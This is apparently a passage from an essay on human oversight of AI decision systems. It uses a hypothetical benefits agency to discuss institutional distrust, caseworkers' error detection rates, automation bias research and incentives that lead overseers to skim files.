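| Normative certainty | Contradictory or collapsing rules | Caseworkers and claimants know what counts as a valid refusal |
| Stability | Radical change | The criteria do not shift with every software update |
| Transparency | Secrecy | Claimants can find out how the agency reviews recommendations and how often it gets them wrong |
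| Familiarity | Strangeness | Claimants recognise the process and can follow its steps |
| Accountability | Arbitrary power | Someone outside the agency can demand an explanation and impose a penalty |

Favourable conditions are not enough, because people must also be willing and able to take advantage of them. Sztompka thinks this depends partly on resources such as money, a secure job, education and useful contacts. Warren reports that Offe and the sociologist Orlando Patterson explain this by arguing that people with more resources run less risk when they trust strangers. Benefits claimants are short of several of these resources. A wrong refusal that would annoy a well-paid professional could leave a claimant unable to pay the rent, so the claimant needs stronger assurance from the same institution.

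### Twelve principles and their suspicions

Sztompka goes on to argue that democratic government promotes these conditions, and that it does so through principles that institutionalise distrust. The summary by Фреик lists ten of them, while Laux, working from a shorter essay, counts twelve. Sztompka spells out the suspicion behind limits on an institution's powers, which is that institutions tend to expand, monopolise decisions and abuse what power they have. Every other principle on the longer list answers a suspicion as well:

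| Democratic principle | The suspicion behind it |
|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People in authority may have no right to it |
| Periodic elections and terms of office | Rulers will not give up power of their own accord |
| Majority and collective decisions | A single decision-maker may be biased, mistaken or corrupt |
| Division of powers, checks and balances, limited competence | Institutions will expand and abuse their powers |
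| Rule of law and independent courts | Officials will act arbitrarily, and dependent judges will let them |
| Constitutionalism and judicial review | Legislators will bend the law to suit themselves |
| Litigation | People and institutions will break their obligations if nobody can sue them |
| Due process | Courts and police may prejudge a case |
| Civic rights | Authorities will neglect citizens who have no claim against them |
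| Law enforcement | Some citizens will not obey the law voluntarily |
| Universalism and fairness | Officials will favour some people over others |
| Open communication | People in power will hide or distort information |

Law enforcement reflects distrust of citizens rather than rulers, and collective decisions guard against honest mistakes as well as bad motives. None of the principles depends on evidence against the current office-holder, so even a president with a spotless record has to leave at the end of the term.

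### Why suspicion can breed trust

Sztompka's first paradox is that people trust a democracy because distrust is part of its structure. He describes the democratic principles as "backup or insurance" for people willing to risk trusting. In *The Experience of Trust*, the sociologist Jack Barbalet (2019) similarly argues that institutions in Western societies punish people who abuse trust and compensate their victims, so trusting a stranger carries some risk but isn't reckless.

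Punishment and compensation affect different terms in Coleman's condition from the previous section. A threat of punishment may raise p, the chance that the other party honours the trust, by making the caseworker more careful. Compensation lowers L, the loss if they don't. In the earlier example, a loss of £450 against a gain of £50 meant that p had to exceed 0.9. Suppose an outside auditor reopens every wrong refusal and gets the claimant £300 back. L falls to £150, and p need only exceed 0.75. Even if caseworkers catch nothing and 15% of refusals are wrong, accepting a refusal gains the claimant £20 on average. Without the auditor, it would lose them £25.

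In this example, the claimant can sensibly depend on the arrangement as a whole without having any reason to trust the caseworkers. That is a benefit, but an agency could also use it as an excuse to neglect review. If compensation is cheaper than careful review, the agency may let caseworkers keep approving whatever the AI recommends and pay for the errors that come to light. Claimants whose losses money cannot repair, such as someone who has already lost a home, would be worse off than the average claimant.

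Sztompka describes another way checks create trust, which he calls *pre-commitment*. People sometimes bind themselves more tightly than they have to, as a couple does by marrying in church to show that they are serious. According to Sztompka, once that option exists, it changes the trust people place in every marriage, because a partner who declines it attracts suspicion. Independent audits might have the same effect. An agency whose caseworkers never open a file would have good reason to avoid an audit, so if most agencies accepted audits, claimants would have reason to suspect one that refused.

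### Checks held in reserve

The second paradox concerns how often these powers should be used. Sztompka argues that institutionalised distrust does most for trust when it is held in reserve and used sparingly, only after a significant breach. When controls are constantly in use, citizens suspect that something is wrong with the system and that the authorities distrust them. They respond with more distrust, which then seems to call for more control. Occasional enforcement starts the opposite cycle, because it reassures people that breaches are rare and are dealt with.

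Sztompka contrasts this with autocracy, where the ruler demands trust directly, treats doubt as disloyalty and keeps citizens under surveillance in case they fail to comply. He thinks this produces pervasive distrust. An agency that told claimants to trust its caseworkers but refused to publish anything about their work would resemble the autocrat in asking for trust without accepting any of the vulnerability that makes trust reasonable.

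The second paradox is hard to apply to oversight. A power may go unused because caseworkers rarely fail or because nobody is paying attention, and outsiders cannot tell which. If only two claimants appeal in a year, refusals may be sound, or claimants may not know that they can appeal. The solution is probably to separate inspection from punishment. An auditor can sample files every week and still seldom need to order a correction or discipline anyone. The routine sampling shows whether those stronger powers are going unused for a good reason.

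The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite (1998) offers a version of the argument that helps to explain why routine checks need not damage relations at work. He starts from the common experience that distrust harms workplaces and personal relations. But the more people trust, the more opportunities there are to betray them. He therefore proposes building distrust deeply into institutions so that people can trust each other as much as possible in daily life.

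Laux recounts the example of the jury. Appointing twelve jurors institutionalises the suspicion that some may be corrupt, without accusing any of them. Suppose one person in twenty would take a bribe, and that jurors' honesty is independent. A lone juror would be corruptible 5% of the time, but the chance that all twelve are is practically zero, so a conviction that must be unanimous is almost impossible to buy. The same jury is more vulnerable to obstruction, because the chance that at least one of the twelve is corruptible is about 46%, and one juror may be enough to block a unanimous verdict. Adding people therefore protects only against the kind of abuse that the decision rule makes harder.

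Braithwaite is also known for the *regulatory pyramid*, a model he developed with the legal scholar Ian Ayres. At the base, regulators rely on persuasion and assume that those they regulate mean to comply. If persuasion fails, they move up to warnings, then penalties, and finally something like the loss of a licence. They move back down when cooperation resumes. Regulators can be trusting at the base because everyone knows they can turn to harsher measures.

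At the benefits agency, an auditor who found a run of missed errors might first talk them through with the caseworker. The auditor would involve the manager only if the errors continued, and the regulator would suspend the AI system only after that. The pyramid fits Sztompka's second paradox well, because it gives the people in charge a rule for keeping severe measures in reserve. It works only if somebody detects failures at the base and the people at the top are willing to act.

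### What the evidence about democracies shows

Sztompka tests his theory on Poland. Under communism, he finds, people distrusted official institutions and information but readily believed what they heard privately. After the reforms, people who had expected a great deal distrusted almost every institution, a condition he calls post-revolutionary malaise. Trust recovered from the mid-1990s as elections changed governments peacefully and people saw democratic institutions work. But the economy was also growing quickly, a younger generation was coming of age and Poland had a prospect of joining Western alliances, so we can't tell from this one case how much of the recovery came from institutional checks.

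Comparisons between countries are less favourable. Warren reports that the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, using surveys from 41 countries in the 1990s, did not find that democratic institutions play an important part in causing trust between people. That trust was correlated with economic development and varied with a country's religious tradition. This is a problem for the claim that democracy creates a culture of trust, but less of a problem for the idea that checks make officials behave better, which the surveys did not measure.

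Sztompka himself noted in *Worrying about Trust* (2007) that trust in rulers and public institutions had been falling steadily even as democracy spread around the world. He discussed several possible causes, including monitoring bodies that fail to control abuses, and suggested that globalisation might be undermining the conditions on which trust depends. He admitted that nobody had a confirmed theory of distrust. Hardin and Inglehart offer a more optimistic reading, in which citizens have become better judges of when trust makes sense.

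High trust is not a reliable sign of health either. Marta Kołczyńska finds in *Does political trust strengthen democracy?* that the effects of political trust depend on circumstances, and that rising trust may sometimes even favour democratic decline. An example would be a government that removes checks on its power as it grows more popular.

### From a democracy to a benefits agency

Sztompka's theory does not apply directly to a single oversight arrangement. A culture of trust develops over decades and covers a whole society, whereas the agency may have introduced its AI system last year. Citizens of a democracy also have some control over its checks because they can vote, but claimants do not choose the agency's auditor. And a culture of trust formed under good courts and honest elections might lead people to trust a badly run AI system.

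Trust in one institution also does not always carry over to another. *Conditional Values (2026)*, a study of attitudes to AI, stresses that trust in an AI system's competence, trust in technology companies and trust in government regulators are not interchangeable. It also describes a "substitution pathway", in which people find AI attractive because they distrust the humans who would otherwise decide. Research by Maria Molina and Shyam Sundar on content moderation supports the possibility of such a pathway. Claimants who think that caseworkers are prejudiced might therefore trust the AI more and its human overseers less, whatever their general view of the state.

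Explaining why people trust an institution also doesn't show that they should. Sztompka's explanation would still hold if the insurance were an illusion that everybody believed in. He recognises this danger and expects blind trust to collapse as betrayals accumulate, but that would be too late for the people the institution had already harmed.

Laux, who brought Sztompka's idea into the debate on AI oversight, addresses this gap by putting trustworthiness before trust. In his account, building distrust into oversight should directly make the overseers more trustworthy, and should inspire trust only indirectly, by giving people the opportunity to trust with good reason. He distinguishes distrust in the design of an institution from distrust among citizens, which he does not recommend. On this basis he condenses Sztompka's twelve principles into six for human oversight.

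The reply fits his earlier criticism of EU policy. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) argued that the Act equates trustworthiness with acceptable risk, and that it is uncertain whether the EU can engineer citizens' trust. If no one can produce trust on command, it makes sense for a regulator to focus on trustworthiness and let people decide for themselves whether to trust.

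Laux's version depends less on Sztompka than it first appears to. It requires that particular checks make particular overseers more competent or less likely to neglect claimants. Whether elections and courts create a general culture of trust matters little to it, so Inglehart's findings do little to weaken it. Whether audits, appeals and similar measures improve overseers in these ways is an empirical question that Sztompka's work on whole societies cannot settle.

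Checks can also restore the link between trust and the reasons for it. Unlike the agency, an auditor with a separate budget and a duty to publish may have good reason to tell claimants about bad reviews. If caseworkers stop opening files, the auditor's next report shows worse results, which gives claimants or their advisers a reason to trust the reviews less. This works only if the auditor is independent and the results reach the public in a form people can understand. A check whose results stay inside the agency may still improve the caseworkers' work, but it doesn't help claimants judge whether to trust that work.

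### When the deployer's interests differ

Even perfect oversight may leave people with reason to distrust an AI system, because the organisation that deploys it may want something the people affected do not. Paaßen and colleagues imagine a health insurer that uses AI to predict customers' future illnesses and raises premiums or refuses cover accordingly. Independent bodies have certified that the system meets every requirement for trustworthy AI. A customer might reasonably distrust it anyway, since the insurer makes money from overestimating risks. The customer may also think that no machine should make such a decision.

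They call this attitude *healthy distrust*, a careful or negative stance, partly rational and partly emotional, towards a particular use of AI in its social setting. It can coexist with trust in the same system. For example, a claimant may trust the agency's AI to add up income correctly but distrust its ability to recognise an unusual family situation. Healthy distrust may also help overseers, who have to expect failures if they are to intervene. However, the psychological evidence is mixed, because distrust leads people to consider more alternatives but also to reject correct information.

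Paaßen and colleagues say that the customer's distrust would be justified even if the insurer did not overcharge anyone. Whether that is right depends on what "justified" means. The distrust is reasonable because a conflict of interest is good evidence that something may be wrong. But if the insurer does treat customers fairly, the distrust is also mistaken, and better evidence ought to reduce it. The objection that a machine should not make the decision is different, because no accuracy figure could address it. Vague unease, which the concept also includes, seems better suited to starting an inquiry than to settling one.

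The example shows that checking the overseers is not enough. Suppose ministers introduce the benefits system mainly to reduce spending and write criteria that exclude people who need help. Even if honest, competent caseworkers applied those criteria correctly to every file, and an auditor confirmed that they had, claimants would still have reason to distrust the arrangement. Unlike the insurer, the agency also has duties to taxpayers, so a difference of interests does not by itself prove that anyone is acting wrongly. But somebody has to be able to examine the system's purpose as well as its mistakes.

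The main practical objection to healthy distrust is that it delays useful technology. Paaßen and colleagues ask how long an institution should wait for people to get over their doubts, and answer that past cases of discrimination and surveillance justify some delay for many current uses. Waiting is harder to justify where the existing process is slow or unfair, because that harms claimants too.

They acknowledge that individual distrust can achieve little. It needs a basis, since people can doubt one thing only by trusting something else, such as their own medical experience or a journalist's report. Many people lack the time or knowledge to find that basis. Others have good grounds for distrust but cannot act on them. A welfare applicant, for example, may have to accept the system's result anyway. A claimant sees one strange refusal, and it takes an advice charity or an auditor with access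 to many files to discover that hundreds of people have received the same one.

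## Can overseers catch the errors they are trusted to catch?

Audits and appeals reach only some of the benefits agency's files, so most wrong recommendations will stand unless a caseworker notices them. The agency can order caseworkers to review every recommendation, but whether this removes errors depends on what they can do with a file and how often they judge it correctly.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

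Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they have four things. *Causal power* is the ability to change the system or its effects. *Epistemic access* is enough knowledge of the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. *Self-control* is the ability to choose any available action and carry it out. *Fitting intentions* are intentions to reduce the risks while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

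Suppose an AI counts a school cook's wages twice, once from a payslip and once from a bank statement, and recommends refusing the cook's claim. A caseworker who opens the file sees the same sum in two places, removes one and approves the claim. But if the software sends the refusal whatever the caseworker enters, the correction has no effect. Sterz and colleagues call such an ineffective choice a pseudo-option, and give the example of a stop button that doesn't work. If the screen shows only the cook's total income, even a caseworker with full authority and good intentions can't see that the wages were counted twice.

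Self-control can fail even when the overseer means well. The caseworker's mind may have wandered by the time they reach the cook's file, the ninetieth of the day. Sterz and colleagues describe someone who oversees a fleet of driverless cars, a job so uneventful that no normal person could stay attentive. Finally, a caseworker may see the double entry and let the refusal stand, perhaps because correcting it is a nuisance. An overseer with bad intentions can even add harm, for example by overriding an admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly, out of racism. Any one of these failures can leave the cook without money, even when the other three conditions hold.

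The first three conditions are also the conditions for being morally responsible for an outcome, so Sterz and colleagues summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A caseworker whose screen does not show the payslip is therefore not to blame for the decision to refuse the cook, even if the caseworker's name is on the letter.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough. Most competent caseworkers probably meet all four conditions fairly well and still misjudge some files. To find out whether their reviews are worth having, the agency has to count the errors they catch and the errors they miss.

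### Errors fixed and errors created

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analysing oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as finding a tumour on a scan. An overseer's *hit rate* is the share of wrong outputs they catch, and their *false override rate* is the share of correct outputs they overturn.

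Suppose the agency's AI makes 10,000 recommendations and 5% are wrong. Caseworkers catch 60% of the wrong ones and overturn 4% of the rest.

| | Caseworker overturns it | Caseworker lets it stand |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong recommendation (500)** | 300 errors fixed | 200 errors missed |
| **Right recommendation (9,500)** | 380 errors created | 9,120 correct decisions |

After the review, 580 decisions are wrong, compared with 500 without it. The agency could still truthfully announce that its caseworkers catch most of the AI's mistakes. Caseworkers wrongly override only 4% of the AI's correct recommendations, but there are 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one, so caseworkers have far more chances to introduce an error than to fix one.

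To find the break-even point, let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, h the hit rate and f the false override rate. Review fixes a share h × e of all recommendations and spoils a share f × (1 − e). It reduces the number of errors only if

h × e > f × (1 − e)

With h at 0.6 and e at 0.05, f must be below 0.03/0.95, or about 3.2%. This means more than half of the caseworkers' overrides must be right, but in the example only 300 of 680 are. The condition assumes that a recommendation is either right or wrong, so that overturning a wrong one corrects it. If caseworkers also set the amount of a benefit, they may replace one wrong figure with another, and review must be more accurate to break even.

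The condition becomes harder to meet as the AI improves. If only 1% of recommendations are wrong and caseworkers still catch 60% of those, they must overturn fewer than about 0.6% of the right ones. If they still overturned 4% of the right ones, then in 10,000 cases they would fix 60 errors and create 396, leaving 436 wrong decisions where the AI alone would have made 100.

Counting errors treats them as equally harmful, which they seldom are. If a missed error does M units of harm and a wrong override does W, review reduces harm when h × e × M is greater than f × (1 − e) × W. In the example, this requires a missed error to be more than about 1.3 times as harmful as a wrong override. If it is twice as harmful, the limit on the false override rate rises from 3.2% to 6.3%. A missed error might be twice as harmful if caseworkers mostly overturn refusals, because it then leaves someone without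 money for rent, while a wrong override pays someone who isn't entitled. If they mostly overturn approvals, a wrong override could be the more harmful mistake.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Both rates depend on an overseer's *sensitivity* and *threshold*. Sensitivity is how well they can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The threshold, which Langer and colleagues call response bias, is how much evidence of an error they need before they intervene. If two caseworkers have the same sensitivity, the more suspicious one catches more errors but also overturns more correct decisions.

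The usual measure of sensitivity, d′, assumes that every file gives the caseworker some impression of wrongness, that this impression varies along a bell curve, and that wrong recommendations give a stronger impression on average. The measure is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. For the agency's caseworkers, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.04) is −1.75, so d′ is 2.0.

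The best threshold depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies signal detection to people who check AI-assisted work, gives a formula for it. If only the costs of mistakes matter, an overseer should intervene when the evidence is at least

(1 − e)/e × W/M

times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. With 5% errors and equal harms, that is 19 times. The rates in the example imply that the caseworkers intervene at about 4.5 times. A file that only just meets that standard has roughly a one-in-five chance of being wrong, so they are overturning some recommendations that are probably right.

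If the same caseworkers waited for the stronger evidence, their hit rate would fall to about 32% and their false override rate to 0.7%. They would fix 160 errors and create about 64, leaving 404 wrong decisions. That is fewer than at their present threshold, even though they would catch fewer errors. But the present threshold would be about right if a missed error did four times as much harm as a wrong override. Setting the threshold is therefore partly a decision about whose losses matter most, and it shouldn't be left to each caseworker's temperament.

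In practice, people's thresholds for flagging errors change with the number of errors they encounter. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people labelled items by whether they belonged to a target category. When items in that category were rarer, people missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. In one of the studies, they missed more than half when only 10% of items belonged to the category. This adjustment is sensible if all mistakes are equally bad, but harmful if the agency most wants to avoid misses. An agency also can't assume that a hit rate measured on a batch full of errors will hold in ordinary work.

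Combining several people's judgments usually lowered both kinds of error in these experiments. Suppose three caseworkers judge each file independently and the majority decides. With the original rates, the majority catches about 65% of errors and overturns only 0.5% of right recommendations, which cuts the 500 wrong decisions to about 220. But if each caseworker catches only 40% of errors, the majority catches even fewer, about 35%. In the experiments, too, pooling did not reduce misses where individuals missed more than half. Real caseworkers also tend to overlook the same things, so the true gain is smaller than calculated.

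### Do people improve on the AI?

The largest body of evidence on this point is now mostly dated. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments on the performance of people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. MIT Sloan, where the research took place, reports that combinations were most promising in tasks where people outperformed the AI and in creating content. Checking someone's eligibility for a benefit fits neither category if the AI is already better at it than people are.

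Vaccaro and colleagues collected experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI systems in them are far behind current ones. The result is still not reassuring, because better systems make fewer errors and, under the break-even condition, fewer errors leave less room for a reviewer to help.

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports that in medical diagnosis, baggage screening, face matching and the detection of fake reviews, people have done better with an AI's help than without it, but not as well as the AI alone. The article suggests three causes: people feel responsible and want to contribute, they underestimate the system's accuracy, and they are more likely to dismiss advice they think comes from an AI than the same advice from a person. Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues examined this problem for highly reliable systems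 in 2025.

Telling people how reliable a system is may not solve this. In an older experiment, *The effect of known decision support reliability*, researchers told participants that a system was right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time, or told them nothing. Only the participants who were told 100% followed it systematically. In every other group, participants using the system were right less often than the system alone. People who know that a system is right 90% of the time but cannot tell when it is wrong would do best to follow it every time, which would mean no longer overseeing it.

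### When the AI is wrong

An average over all cases can hide how well overseers perform when the AI has made a mistake, which is when oversight is needed. *Automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, matters most in those cases. It can lead people to follow wrong advice or to overlook a problem that the system failed to flag.

In a well-known experiment, radiologists were much less accurate when they were given wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did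 better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong. The AI was simulated and unusually unreliable, so the exact figures may not apply to a real clinic.

Other experiments report much lower rates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then could revise their estimate after seeing an AI's. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they replaced a correct judgment with the AI's wrong one. In another 29, the AI led them to correct a mistake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy on an identification task. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9% of trials, and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice.

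These percentages are not comparable with the mammogram results. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, whereas a hit rate would count only the cases where the AI was wrong. The participants in both of these studies also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, while the radiologists rated mammograms that came with a suggestion. Sterz and colleagues discuss answering before seeing the AI's answer as a possible protection, because people who see the system's answer first tend to notice whatever supports it.

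The choice of participants also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing something close to their real job, and the few that found bias among such experts found weaker effects. Expertise is not always enough, as the radiologists show, but automation bias among online workers with no stake in the task is weak evidence of how trained caseworkers would perform.

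Recent trials with doctors nevertheless find that the problem persists with large language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, randomly assigned doctors to receive advice that was free of errors or advice that included some. All the doctors had training in AI and could choose whether to use it. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the announcement of a talk about the research, reports that confident but wrong diagnoses lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. Because the comparison was with error-free advice, part of this loss is help the doctors missed out on rather than harm to judgments they would have got right alone.

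In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the fair mark if the score was attributed to an AI. When it was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. If the same is true of benefits decisions, caseworkers would correct overly strict decisions less fully when they came from an AI than when they came from a colleague. Nobody has shown that this happens, and a refusal of benefits is more serious than a low mark, so caseworkers may behave differently.

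### When the error is unfairness

Anyone would call a double-counted wage an error, but Langer and colleagues point out that someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count hits and misses for unfair outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025) imagine a hiring system whose developer sets minimum selection rates for minority groups. They ask whether an overseer at the company using the system is bound by the developer's view of fairness. If the two disagree, the same override could count as a hit or a mistake, depending on whose view is applied.

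*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest experiments on this kind of oversight, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose an employee or borrower from each of 12 pairs of these people. Each professional's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

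One group of professionals made decisions without AI. A second group received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no less likely to follow the generic AI than the fair one. Those who decided without AI tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, and the fair AI did not remove the nationality bias. The professionals' own preferences for certain kinds of applicant influenced their choices to about the same degree with either AI or with none.

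Yet they did not follow the AI closely. They chose the applicant it preferred only about 55% of the time, even when the difference in overall grade was large, and most would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. But their data show that an organisation can have both problems at once. Professionals ignored much of the advice that would have helped them, and the AI's weak influence still produced discrimination because it always pushed in the same direction.

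The experiment tested a professional who uses AI to make a choice, which is what many organisations mean by oversight, rather than someone whose separate job is to look for bias. The standard matters because the generic AI was the more accurate of the two, at about 91% compared with 85%. A professional who overrode it to avoid discrimination would sometimes have chosen an applicant who did worse. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

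### Where human review has helped

The best-known success comes from child welfare in the United States, where a software fault gave some call screeners wrong risk scores for families. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that the screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong (described in Gupta 2020, *Research summary*). The screeners also had information from the call, so they could notice a score that did not fit it.

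Clinicians who correct notes made by speech-recognition software have a similar advantage, because they were present at the conversation. *For the record*, a review of such software, reports that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The break-even condition helps explain such a large gain, since a reviewer has few correct outputs to spoil when well over half of the outputs contain an error. Clinicians still found omissions particularly hard to spot, because nothing on the page is wrong. An AI summary that left out a claimant's disability payment would be dangerous for the same reason.

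In a randomised trial of AI advice on heart disease, general cardiologists reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of the AI's responses. According to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, the cardiologists usually identified these statements, and assessments made with the AI had fewer errors and were preferred by evaluators. But the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it excludes any false statements they missed.

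Some people may be consistently good at this work. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes a study in which some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. The agency might gain more from finding such caseworkers than from asking everyone to be vigilant, if their records are long enough to rule out luck.

Results from other public services are less clear. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded scores in the middle of the range. Those scores would therefore have little effect, whether right or wrong. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) gave employment caseworkers predictions of how long job seekers would be out of work, to steer effort towards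 those at most risk. The caseworkers changed their beliefs and behaviour, but not in the intended way. An overseer can understand an output correctly and still act on it in a way the designers did not expect.

### What makes overseers better at it

Training clearly helps doctors to use AI, but there is little evidence that it helps them catch errors. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that diagnostic accuracy was 27.5 percentage points higher among doctors who could use a language model than among those who could not. KAUST credits this gain to an AI literacy programme, but all 60 doctors had the training, so the trial cannot show what the training added. In the trial that gave doctors wrong advice, trained doctors still lost accuracy. Sterz and colleagues point to a more specific approach, in which overseers practise on real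 system errors, and cite research in which it improved detection.

People also learn less from experience than one might hope. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* tested 185 medical students, of whom 65 became more accurate with AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than the remaining students did, but could not reliably tell whether that influence had helped or hurt. Caseworkers who never find out how their overrides turned out have the same problem. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for this kind of feedback and clearer guidance on when to override.

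Explanations often fail to protect people from wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* reports a study in which participants tried to recognise patients who were heading for an emergency. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60%, but when the AI was badly wrong, their performance collapsed, even though they could see data that contradicted the prediction.

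Pointing reviewers to the evidence seems to work better than explaining the system's reasoning. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that cites relevant passages for people checking whether a creditor's court filings meet the legal requirements when the defendant has not responded. Reviewers who used the tool were more accurate and 24 to 34% faster than those working unaided, and they correctly rejected far more filings in one category of serious error. This comparison does not show whether the reviewers improved on the tool's own answers. For the cook's claim, the equivalent would be a screen that shows the payslip and the bank statement side by side.

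Other features of an interface affect how people detect errors, though accuracy figures don't always show the effect. Two online experiments in *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* found that the information people received before and during a checking task affected how well they found mistakes in data that an AI had extracted. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that a system that recommends an answer shifts people's threshold for accepting evidence, while one that presents evidence for and against several hypotheses leaves that threshold about the same as without AI. Two designs could therefore have the same accuracy but different proportions of missed errors and wrong overrides. Asking people to think about a case before they see the AI's answer also seems to reduce the answer's influence on them, although Sterz and colleagues note that users like the system less as a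 result.

Making errors easier to correct is probably worthwhile. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's annotations. They corrected fewer errors when correcting them took extra work. If a caseworker has to fill in a form to overturn a refusal but can confirm it with one click, the agency should expect to miss more errors.

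There is less evidence about limits on workload. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts gave in to wrong advice about 7% of the time whether or not they were under time pressure, but when they did, the estimates made under pressure were further from the truth. The comparison is rough because experts gave in to wrong advice in only 38 cases in total, and a few minutes of pressure in an experiment may have little in common with a year of quotas. Caseworkers presumably can't check payslips they have no time to open, but the agency would have to find out from its own caseworkers how many files they can review in a day before the hit rate drops.

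## What would make an overseer look away?

A caseworker may be good at spotting errors, have the payslip and the bank statement on the screen, and still let the school cook's refusal stand. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, this caseworker lacks self-control or fitting intentions, but that doesn't explain why an ordinary, decent employee would lack them. The most likely causes are time quotas, boredom, fear of blame for overriding the system, loyalty to the employer, and dependence on the party under review. How strong each one is depends partly on whether the overseer can still change the decision (first-degree oversight) or can only correct it later (second-degree). The entries below are inferences from what each job involves, not measurements.

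| Pressure | First-degree overseers, such as caseworkers | Second-degree overseers, such as auditors and appeals bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Time quotas | Strong, because the next claim is always waiting | Weaker, because an auditor who runs short of time can examine fewer files and say so |
| Boredom | Strong, because most checks find nothing | Weak in appeals, where somebody has already complained, but strong in routine sampling |
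| Fear of blame for overriding | Strong, because an override carries the caseworker's name | Weak, because correcting decisions is the job |
| Loyalty to the employer | Present, for example when caseworkers share the agency's wish to save money | Strong for internal auditors and compliance staff, weak for outsiders |
| Dependence on the party overseen | Present when the manager who chose the AI also writes the caseworker's appraisal | Strong when the agency pays the auditor or controls access to the files |

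### What careful review costs the caseworker

A small model shows how some of these pressures work. It follows the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that people weigh the gain from an offence against the chance and size of the punishment. Suppose a careful review costs the caseworker c in time and effort, compared with simply clicking "confirm". An auditor rechecks a share q of all files. If the caseworker skimmed a file that the auditor rechecks, there is a chance m that the carelessness shows, and the caseworker then pays a penalty F, such as a lost bonus. Skimming saves c but costs q × m × F on average, so a purely self-interested caseworker reviews carefully only if

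q × m × F > c

Let c be £2 a file, F £50 and m 0.5. Skimming then costs the caseworker £25 on average for each file the auditor rechecks, so the auditor must recheck at least 8% of files, the rate at which skimming costs as much as it saves. If the auditor rechecks only 5%, skimming saves £2 a file and costs £1.25 on average.

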